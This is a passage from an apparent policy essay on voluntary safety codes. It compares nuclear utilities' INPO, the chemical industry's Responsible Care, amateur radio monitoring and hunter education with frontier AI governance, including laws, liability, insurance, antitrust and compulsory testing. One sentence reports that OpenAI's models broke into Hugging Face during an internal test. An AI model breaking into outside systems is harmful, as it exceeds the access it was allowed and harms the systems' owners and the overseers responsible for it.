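INPO probably did make reactors safer, because it spread warnings quickly and put pressure on poor performers that were still within the law. Its success may also lead the government to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut back its management reviews because INPO was doing similar work, and Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer plant inspections. If utilities listen to INPO partly because they fear the NRC, those cuts could weaken INPO as well as the NRC.

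### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 58 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of the chemical industry, up from 40 per cent in 1980. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that the programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste, for instance, by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove,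 but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Most chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care, which makes it easier to evaluate than INPO. King and Lenox used the emissions data that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

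Members started out dirtier than similar companies, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had not speeded up members' improvement, and were cautious about saying it had slowed it. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in those years, so a member could truthfully advertise progress that companies outside the programme were making too.

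King and Lenox suspected that some companies used membership as a "smoke screen". A careless company could join, look the same from outside as a careful one, and escape some of the pressure to improve.

Comparisons like this can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If those that find it hardest to cut pollution are the keenest to join, members will look bad even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey. Local pressure there might persuade Dow to join, and membership would then cover Dow's plant in Louisiana, although the pressure gave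 Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana.

Their final study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The exact figure is doubtful because the earlier version, which had a smaller sample, found increases in only some of its analyses. Those increases were 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

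The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

A code might prevent accidents but not pollution because accidents do more harm to the company itself. An explosion can kill its workers, stop production and make the news. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, slowly, and it is often hard to prove which plant was responsible. In the compliance model, h is large for the explosion and small for the emissions. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, AI companies are likely to cooperate best on dangers that would harm them directly, such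 as the theft of model weights, and worst on harm that nobody can trace to a particular model.

### What outside certification changed

The association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, answered its critics by changing the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), certification by independent auditors began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

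If certification worked, members' plants should have improved more after 2005 than plants outside the programme. The same three economists tested this in their final article, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), using the emissions of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They also found no significant effect, although serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement.

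The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, whereas a laboratory that tests a climbing rope checks whether the rope holds. Certification also came late, when members had less room to do better than other companies, because American laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

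King has argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that clear and impartial evaluation appears necessary for a programme to work. The later studies suggest it isn't sufficient. If an AI company's safety framework required too little, an auditor could confirm that the company had followed every step and the public would still be no safer.

### A reputation held in common

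Even if Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, companies may have kept paying for it because it protected the reputation they shared as an industry, as Barnett and King (2008) suggest in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. Outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they blame both. Barnett and King cite an earlier finding that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than those of the company making the recall. According to the researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

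Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal. They compared the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations in the five days after each accident to the prices they would have expected without the accident.

| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same branch of the industry |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal, 1980–1984 | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, 1985–1989 | about 1.1% |
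| After Responsible Care began, 1990–2000 | negligible |

After 1989, an accident did less damage to other companies' share prices if a member of Responsible Care had caused it. Companies outside the programme benefited as much as members did, without paying for it. Barnett and King think the programme reassured people by opening plants to visitors, explaining precautions, and coordinating emergency responses. They found no sign that investors had forgotten Bhopal, though something else that changed around 1990 could have contributed.

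King and Lenox had already warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem. An AI safety body could do the same, and its members might consider it a success because customers and politicians had stopped worrying. The fall in chemical accidents suggests, however, that a programme companies adopt for their reputation may still prevent some disasters.

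### Physicists in 1939 and biologists in 1975

Researchers have sometimes agreed to hold back dangerous work before any disaster happened. Jia Yuan Loke's 2021 paper *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examined 20 possible examples of private groups governing a risky technology. Six seemed reasonably similar to AI development and were documented well enough to study, and Loke judged two of those six the most successful.

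In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and asked colleagues in other countries to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard's first attempt failed. He kept trying as the war made the danger more obvious, and Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing how well carbon would work in a reactor. In 1940 the National Academy of Sciences and the journals set up a system to hold back sensitive papers. Editors could then stop a paper even if its author wanted to publish it, so researchers no longer had to rely on everyone's restraint.

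In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some worried about creating a harmful organism by accident, and leading scientists called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was among those who opposed the recommendations. The National Institutes of Health then made following the recommendations a condition of its funding, which gave it leverage over most academic laboratories.

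Loke found five things that seemed to help:

- an obvious danger
- a threat of government action
- a small field
- support from gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers
- support from eminent scientists.

Loke initially spent only an hour or two on each of the 20 examples, and warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. Still, the role of gatekeepers stands out. AI companies don't need a journal's permission to train a model or a public grant to pay for it. For them, the nearest equivalents to journals and funders are large customers and the suppliers of chips and computing power. Loke describes how big drug companies pressed the makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. A bank or hospital group could similarly refuse to buy an AI model that nobody outside the developer had tested.

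### How AI companies compare

| | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A few dozen, all in INPO | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 were in Responsible Care in the 1990s | Twelve with published frameworks in December 2025 |
| Competition for customers | Very little when INPO began | Direct | Direct and fast-moving |
| Information they guard | Candid criticism of their plants | Products and processes | Methods that could help a rival catch up |
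| Insurance | A jointly owned insurer and pooled liability | Commercial insurers, more cautious after Bhopal | Little experience of large losses |
| Regulator | One, with power to shut any plant | Several, with detailed emissions data | Several, with partial powers |

AI companies are few, as the utilities were, but they compete for customers, which makes it much harder for them to found a similar institute. Most utilities in 1979 were the only electricity suppliers in their areas, so they lost no customers by teaching one another how to run a reactor. INPO survived after some states opened their electricity markets to competition, starting in the 1990s. That is mildly encouraging, but keeping an established institute going is easier than persuading rivals to found one.

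Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI companies than it was for utilities. INPO keeps its reports from the public but shares its warnings with every plant. An AI company may not want its rivals to see even the evidence an inspector needs. Partly for that reason, Anthropic had METR remove much of the evidence from its November assessment.

Newcomers are a problem for both industries. Camacho reports that, of the nine companies in the US Department of Energy's pilot programme for new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet understand how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, and that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors needed careful thought. Those may be fair points, but a start-up with no working reactor also has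 less to lose if another company's accident shuts down the industry. The same is true of a new AI company that has yet to earn much from its models.

### Could AI companies build their own INPO?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already warn one another about flaws and attacks, which is part of INPO's job, but the Forum doesn't inspect anyone. An AI institute could employ its own inspectors, bar them from moving to another developer for a year or two, and give each company a grade that all the chief executives would see. It would have to visit more often than every 17 months, since a developer may release several models in that time.

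Confidential grades might suit AI companies for the reasons INPO gave, but they would leave the public uninformed about a danger it mostly bears. One compromise would be to give a company time to fix a problem in private and publish its grade if it failed. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that such a deadline would be useful.

Rivals in an institute would also need a reason to care about one another's mistakes. The legal scholar Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed "shared residual liability", under which the other frontier developers would help pay for damage that the company at fault could not afford. If a disaster cost $300 billion and the developer responsible could pay $100 billion, five others splitting the rest would each owe $40 billion. That is a far stronger incentive to inspect a rival than the $5 million per reactor that utilities faced in 1979. The scheme could also be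 unfair, because a careful company would have to pay for a reckless one it had no power to stop. It would therefore make sense only if the companies could inspect one another and the law could compel the reckless ones to take part.

### Insurers as private regulators

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) would give much of this work to an insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

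Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by charging risky policyholders more, making them pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. This is most likely for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because a company's customers do little to punish it for harming other people.

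Trout does not expect this to happen without government help, and proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude. A single specialist insurer would cover them all, ideally one they owned together, as the utilities own theirs. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer it owned alone. Having one insurer would also prevent a known problem, in which competing insurers charge too little and ask too few questions in order to win customers.

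The insurance would be very difficult to price. Suppose a developer's chance of causing a $100 billion disaster in a given year is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. A fair annual premium would be $100 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second. But even at the higher risk, the developer would have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years, so the insurer could learn little from a clean record about which premium was right. It would have to rely on inspections, and its inspectors would face the same arguments about access and secrecy that METR has faced.

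The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer pays mainly for their own losses, such as a damaged plant or the cost of replacement electricity. The utilities want it to be strict with careless members because the others have to fund those members' claims. An insurer for AI catastrophes would mostly compensate outsiders, and only up to the policy limit. Its owners would still want to avoid paying for one another's disasters, but they would have no financial reason to worry about damage above that limit.

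## The role of the state behind voluntary codes

An insurer could cover every AI developer only if a law required them all to join. Nuclear utilities may follow the guidance of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down their plants. Amateur radio also relies on the state, and its operators and their regulator have set out their respective roles in writing.

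### A licence that leaves room for custom

Anyone in the United States who wants to transmit on the amateur bands needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Applicants take a multiple-choice exam on the rules, operating practice, electronics and safety. The first class of licence, Technician, requires 26 right answers out of 35. Harder exams lead to the General and Amateur Extra classes, each of which opens more frequencies. Licensed volunteers give the exams, and a committee of amateurs writes the questions and publishes them all in advance. The FCC issues the licence and can take it away.

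Where no specific rule applies, amateur radio operators must follow "good engineering and good amateur practice", which the regulations don't define. Nobody may claim a frequency as their own, and operators must cooperate in choosing channels. Amateurs fill in much of the detail with voluntary band plans. Ignoring a band plan is not an offence in itself, but an operator who ignores one and disrupts other people's contacts will find it harder to claim good practice. This arrangement fits Ostrom's principle that governments should leave groups free to make their own rules.

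The American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association for amateur radio, sends written notices to operators under an agreement with the FCC. This arrangement was useful after the earthquake in Haiti in August 2021, when a regional coordinator of the International Amateur Radio Union, a federation of national societies, set aside some frequencies for emergency messages. The union has no legal power over American operators, but ARRL's *August 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) records that licensees in six towns, from Connecticut to Kansas, received notices for operating on those frequencies.

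### Why ARRL replaced its observers

For more than 85 years, ARRL relied on volunteers called Official Observers, who listened to the bands and wrote to operators who broke the rules. The FCC then closed several regional offices, cut its field staff and asked ARRL for a new arrangement. ARRL's board agreed in July 2018 to replace the observers with Volunteer Monitors, and the old programme closed in September 2019.

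The new monitors have closer ties to the FCC and less freedom. ARRL (2018) planned for up to 250 of them, accredited for three years at a time. Its headquarters would coordinate the evidence, and the FCC would make the final decisions. Monitors would learn which offences the FCC considered a priority. According to CQ Newsroom's *ARRL Seeking Volunteer Monitors* (2019), applicants had to be ARRL members who had never been in trouble with the FCC, and had to pass an interview and a training course. In return, as ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program* explains, the FCC gives priority to the monitors' cases, which skip its online complaint process.

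Notices now come from headquarters, partly to keep the monitors anonymous. A monitor can report a friend without having to face them, which should make the job easier than a range officer's. But an operator who receives a notice can't ask the monitor what they heard. This matters little when the result is only a letter, and the FCC can send its own agents to listen before it proposes a fine.

### From a recording to a penalty

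A case can pass through five steps:

1. A monitor hears a possible breach and collects evidence, such as a recording, the frequency, the time and the call sign.
2. The programme's coordinator reviews the report. Riley Hollingsworth, a retired FCC enforcement lawyer, took on this job when the programme began.
3. The operator receives an Advisory Notice, which ARRL's *March 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) describes as an attempt to settle the matter informally before the FCC intervenes. It carries no penalty.
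4. If the conduct is flagrant or continues, ARRL refers the case to the FCC.
5. The FCC can issue a formal notice of violation, propose a fine, hold up the renewal of a licence or begin to revoke it.

ARRL's reports usually identify operators only by town, so it is hard to follow one person through every step. The clearest example of the later steps is a General-class licensee in Quakertown, Pennsylvania. Monitors had complained about him, with allegations that included repeated obscenities and failure to give his call sign properly. When he applied to renew his licence in early 2021, the FCC told him it would hold up the application while it reviewed the complaints, and he withdrew it. ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021) notes that this left him with no operating privileges.

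This penalty was severe for the operator, but the FCC only had to delay a form to impose it. That August, a licensee in New Caney, Texas, was one step earlier in the same process. A final notice warned him that his case was going to the FCC, where he faced losing either his licence or his right to transmit by voice.

Most cases end much earlier because they begin with a mistake. Many notices go to Technicians who use FT8, a digital mode for short messages, on the 20- and 40-metre bands. This Week in Amateur Radio's *Volunteer Monitor Program Cautions Against Operating Beyond License Privileges* (2022) explains that Technicians may send Morse code on part of the 40-metre band but may not transmit on 20 metres at all. After a contest in March 2021, 21 operators in 14 states received notices because their voice signals had spread below 7.125 MHz, the lower limit for voice on 40 metres. A voice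 signal there takes up roughly 3 kHz below the frequency on the dial, so part of the signal would have fallen below the limit even with the dial at 7.127 MHz.

The reports for January, February and March 2021 record 11, 10 and 14 notices. Monitors listened for 12,268 hours in those months, or about 350 hours for each notice. They listened for 6,221 hours in October 2021, a record at the time, and for 3,775 hours in June 2022. ARRL refers far fewer cases to the FCC. ARRL's *June 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Activity Report Released* (2021) mentions two referrals, one of which concerned a taxi company in Alaska that was using an amateur band. ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) mentions one referral, along with two cases that the FCC had passed to the monitors.

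More recent totals are harder to find online. ARRL's page for 2026 lists a summary for January and marks every later month as pending, though its magazine has continued to print reports. AK9R (2025), a radio amateur who signs with a call sign, summarised the magazine's report for July 2025, in which Technicians were again using FT8 outside their privileges. AK9R suggested that those who teach new Technicians remind them of the limits. That seems sensible, because each notice corrects only one operator and new operators keep passing the exams. ARRL's counts measure how much its volunteers listen, but not how many people change their behaviour after a notice.

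### Interference that nobody has stopped

Letters do little to stop people who interfere on purpose. The Western Amateur Radio Friendship Association holds a net, or scheduled on-air meeting, on 3.908 MHz. ARRL's *FCC Levies $25,000 Fine on California Radio Amateur for Deliberate Interference* reports that the FCC fined a California licensee $25,000 after its agents heard him transmit over the net at least a dozen times in two evenings.

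Another licensee, in Burney, California, received a notice of violation in July 2016. ARRL's *FCC Notice of Violation Alleges Malicious Interference, Transmitting Music, Failure to Identify* (2016) reports that agents had observed the violations on four occasions the year before. Complaints continued, and an agent drove to Burney on three evenings in November and December 2022, traced the signal to the man's home, and heard recordings playing over the net with no call sign. In May 2023, the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023) proposed a penalty of $24,000, made up of $7,000 for each evening's interference and $1,000 for each evening's missing call sign. In *FCC Enforcement*, an email exchange among ARRL officers, Rick Roderick welcomed the news and wrote that the net had had interference problems "for a number of years".

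A $24,000 fine for jamming a net one evening a week for seven years works out to about $66 an evening. Someone who enjoys annoying others might consider that a fair price. The FCC warned the Burney licensee that further violations could lead to much larger fines or the loss of his licence, but losing a licence stops only people who would obey an order to stay off the air.

Volunteers had little to do with the proposed fine. The FCC based it on complaints and on its own agent's four and a half hours of listening, and did not mention the Volunteer Monitors. Monitors can detect far more breaches than the FCC could alone, which raises p in the compliance model. But large penalties depend on the FCC's field agents, and the FCC had cut their numbers before asking volunteers for help.

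The FCC is also slow when the danger is greater. In January 2025, the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025) fined an Idaho licensee $34,000 for interfering with the US Forest Service's radio communications during a 2021 wildfire. In March 2025, agents in Connecticut heard a licensee pretending to talk to a station that did not exist, and he refused to let them inspect his equipment. The FCC's *Notice of Violation* (2025), issued six months later, gave him 20 days to explain himself.

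### Lawsuits and a club's own rules

A state that lets injured people sue can support a safety code it has never reviewed. Shooting instructors cite the risk of lawsuits as a reason to enforce their rules, as Imel did when warning clubs about their match videos.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a simple test for negligence. A person is negligent if

B < PL

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident that it would prevent, and L is the loss. Suppose that a second range officer costs a club $100 per match and cuts the chance of a $2 million injury by 1 in 10,000. The officer prevents an expected loss of $200, so a club that saved the $100 would be negligent. In the compliance model, a successful claim raises h.

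Courts rarely have such exact numbers, so they often look at what other people in the same activity do. A rule that most clubs follow can become evidence of what reasonable care requires, even for a club that never adopted it. Shooters may weaken the pressure on clubs to follow such rules by signing waivers, which many American courts uphold for ordinary carelessness but not for recklessness.

Liability can also discourage people from writing clear rules. A club that ignores its own strict rule may look worse in court than a club that never had one. The club could enforce the rule, but making it vaguer would be easier. An AI company's lawyers face the same choice when they edit its safety framework.

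### What hunter education can show

Governments can also require people to learn a community's safety rules before they take part. Pennsylvania began hunter education in 1959. The Pennsylvania Game Commission's *Hunting-Related Shooting Incidents* reports that incidents in which someone is shot and injured while hunting or trapping have since fallen by nearly 80 per cent. This is equivalent to a steady fall of about 2.5 per cent a year to 2023.

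The trend is good evidence that hunting became much safer. The commission counts injuries as well as deaths, so better hospitals can't explain it. A drop in the number of hunters could explain part of a fall in incidents, so the commission also tracks the rate per 100,000 licensed hunters.

The trend cannot show how much of the improvement came from the training, let alone from making it compulsory. The state phased in the requirement, starting with young first-time hunters, so for years many hunters had never taken the course. The commission also credits fluorescent orange clothing. Most incidents happen because a hunter fires without identifying the target or when someone is in or near the line of fire, and bright clothing helps prevent both.

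Researchers could separate the effect of training from that of orange clothing by looking at hunters who shoot themselves. Training in gun handling should prevent some of those accidents, but orange clothing doesn't. If self-inflicted accidents fell as fast as those in which hunters shot someone else, the case for training would be much stronger. Researchers could also compare states that introduced the course in different years. Some of this work should be possible because the commission's annual reports record the cause of each incident and the hunter's age and experience.

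### Does a code need a threat behind it?

People who study regulation disagree about whether voluntary codes need legal backing. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and move up a pyramid of penalties only when it fails. They thought persuasion works better when everyone knows that the penalties at the top are severe. The FCC and ARRL have built such a pyramid, with a friendly letter at the bottom and the loss of a licence at the top.

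The threat of a law can also explain why an industry writes a code. Suppose a new law would cost each company 100, and a code would cut the chance of the law from 60 to 20 per cent. The code is then worth up to 40 to each company. If legislators lose interest and the chance is 10 per cent with or without the code, it is worth nothing. On this view, codes should weaken when governments lose interest in legislating. Companies would also want a code just good enough to satisfy legislators, which might be much less than safety requires.

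Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways round them in the past two years, and that "no external standard stood in the way". ARI wants government to have the final say on standards so that people who might benefit from weak oversight do not write the rules that bind them.

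People who distrust legal mandates have two worries. One is that law can crowd out people's own reasons for behaving well. Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis tested this in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000). Villagers in rural Colombia played a game in which they chose how much time to spend gathering firewood, knowing that too much would damage the local water supply. A weakly enforced outside rule made their choices more selfish, and groups did better when they could talk to each other instead. INPO similarly warned that publicity would encourage utilities to aim only for the legal minimum.

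Law can also freeze a practice before anyone knows whether it is good. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that this risk was high in 2023 and 2024, when it was already clear that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon but much less clear how to test for that. A law written then could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. He notes that regulators often lack the knowledge to make good rules early, but that a technology's effects can be hard to manage by the time they are obvious.

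The European Union's AI Act gives this worry some support. Lawmakers wrote it before AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, came into wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes that a system has clear limits when a company releases it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among the people involved, assumptions that hold less well for agents.

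But voluntary codes can be slow too. The UIAA took almost five years to update its standard after the lanyards broke near Walchsee, even though it didn't need legislation to do so. The evidence for crowding out comes mostly from people who already had some goodwill towards one another, and rival AI companies may have less to lose. The Colombian result is a better argument against weak enforcement than against law in general, because the villagers knew they would probably get away with breaking the rule.

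### Laws that build on the companies' own frameworks

AI developers now face several laws that, like the amateur radio rules, set a general duty and leave much of the detail to be specified elsewhere.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents, generally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
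| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026. The American laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its published framework, but let the company decide most of what the framework requires. ARI complains that no existing law ensures that a developer's safety practices are adequate to the risks. This is a fair description of the state laws, but the European duty to reduce risks comes closer to what ARI wants.

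The fines also differ greatly in size. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour. A fine of 3 per cent of its revenue would be $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue. In the compliance model, a $1 million fine adds almost nothing to S, though a public finding that the developer broke the law might cost it more than the fine.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI plays roughly the same role under the AI Act as a band plan does under amateur radio's requirement of "good amateur practice". Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they all have to obey the Act, and the code sets out an accepted way to do so. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

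Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code covers some dangers better than the Act does. For example, the Act does fairly little to address people who misuse agents, while the code requires extensive precautions against misuse. They also warn that the limits on agents could weaken because companies have so much discretion and such a large role in setting standards. Radio amateurs also have a lot of influence over their band plans, but they mostly suffer the interference themselves if a plan is bad.

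### A licence without published rules

The American government's approach to new models is much less predictable. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

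Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the system as licensing in practice, and ARI describes it in almost the same words. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

A radio amateur can read every exam question before the test. The FCC publishes a starting fine for each kind of offence, and the licensee in Burney had 30 days to argue for a lower one. An AI developer cannot prepare this way for a test whose standard is secret. Some questions may need to stay secret, because publishing a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. It is harder to justify keeping secret who decides, how long they may take and how a company can appeal.

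An unpredictable threat may still make companies careful, because after June any developer could see that the government could take a product off the market within days. But companies might respond by trying to please officials instead of making their models safer. ARI wants a clear and fair procedure for restricting a model, so that penalties do not depend on "political whims". Amodei, whose company was the one that had to withdraw its models, also asks for protection against political favouritism.

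### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies without a new AI law, because it can already stop unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that it runs a certain test on every model and then skips the test, the FTC may be able to treat the promise as deceptive. A voluntary commitment can therefore gain legal force even if the company never intended it to.

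CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

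A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not show that either company broke the law. It does give the FTC the power to obtain documents that a company would rather withhold, which METR and other outside evaluators lack. The drawback, as with gun clubs, is that a company that made no promises about safety has none to break. Senate Bill 53 reduces this problem for large developers by requiring them to publish a framework.

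### Amodei's case for compulsory testing

Amodei used to favour laws that only required companies to disclose what they were doing. By June 2026, he thought the risks had become clear enough to justify stronger laws, mainly because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown about AI and cyberattacks. He now compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they can carry passengers.

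Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. A public agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise private evaluators and inspect their work.

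ARI also supports independent testing but would not start with private evaluators. It argues that no independent market for testing exists yet, so the government must do it first and keep the power to step in later. It also wants federal law to replace state laws only in a narrow area, and only if the federal law is strong.

Compulsory testing would delay every developer, so a careful one would not lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests. It would also benefit a large company that can afford the tests more easily than its smaller competitors. That is a reason to check how expensive the tests would be, but it doesn't refute the argument for requiring them.

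A test before release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a thief could steal a model's weights before its release. Amodei would address these dangers by adding security standards and prompt reporting of safety incidents. But the power to block a release would do little about a company that used a dangerous model only for its own research.

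### When competitors agree to slow down

AI companies that agree to slow development together, without a law requiring it, may violate US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new models closely resembles one between oil companies to pump less oil.

On 18 September 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

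The subscribers will have to show there was an agreement. Executives can publicly express the same opinion without agreeing to do anything. In a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors was not enough by itself to sustain such a claim. But executives who discussed dates or computing limits in private would have a much weaker defence.

AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety could not rely on good intentions to defend the agreement. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, and defended it by arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because a group cannot justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies that defended a slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making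 a similar argument.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Companies that warn one another about a flaw or develop a common test usually each remain free to decide what to sell and when. Courts weigh the benefits of such arrangements against any harm to competition. Even a safety standard can raise antitrust problems if one group gains control of the vote. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to a fire-safety association's meeting to vote against plastic conduit, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that their campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

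The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption for AI companies in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a good case for this position, because an exemption wide enough to cover every useful conversation about safety might also cover an agreement on prices, and most cooperation on testing probably doesn't need one. The Justice Department already has a procedure for companies to describe a plan and ask whether the department would object.

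Guidance would help much less with a joint pause. A letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September case. Signing a pledge at the White House, as six companies did that month, doesn't exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act either. Congress could allow a pause under government supervision, as it has allowed some agreements between companies in national emergencies. It could also require the pause, and then the companies would not have to agree on anything.

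## The frontier developers' pledges of September to December 2026

AI companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, but each is free to slow down alone or to promise better safety checks. Between September and December 2026, the chief executives of the leading American developers called for a slower pace, six companies signed a joint pledge on audits, one company postponed training a model, and all six accepted dates for carrying out the pledge. No earlier episode came closer to testing whether frontier developers can build a safety code and enforce it themselves.

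### Amodei's case for pacing

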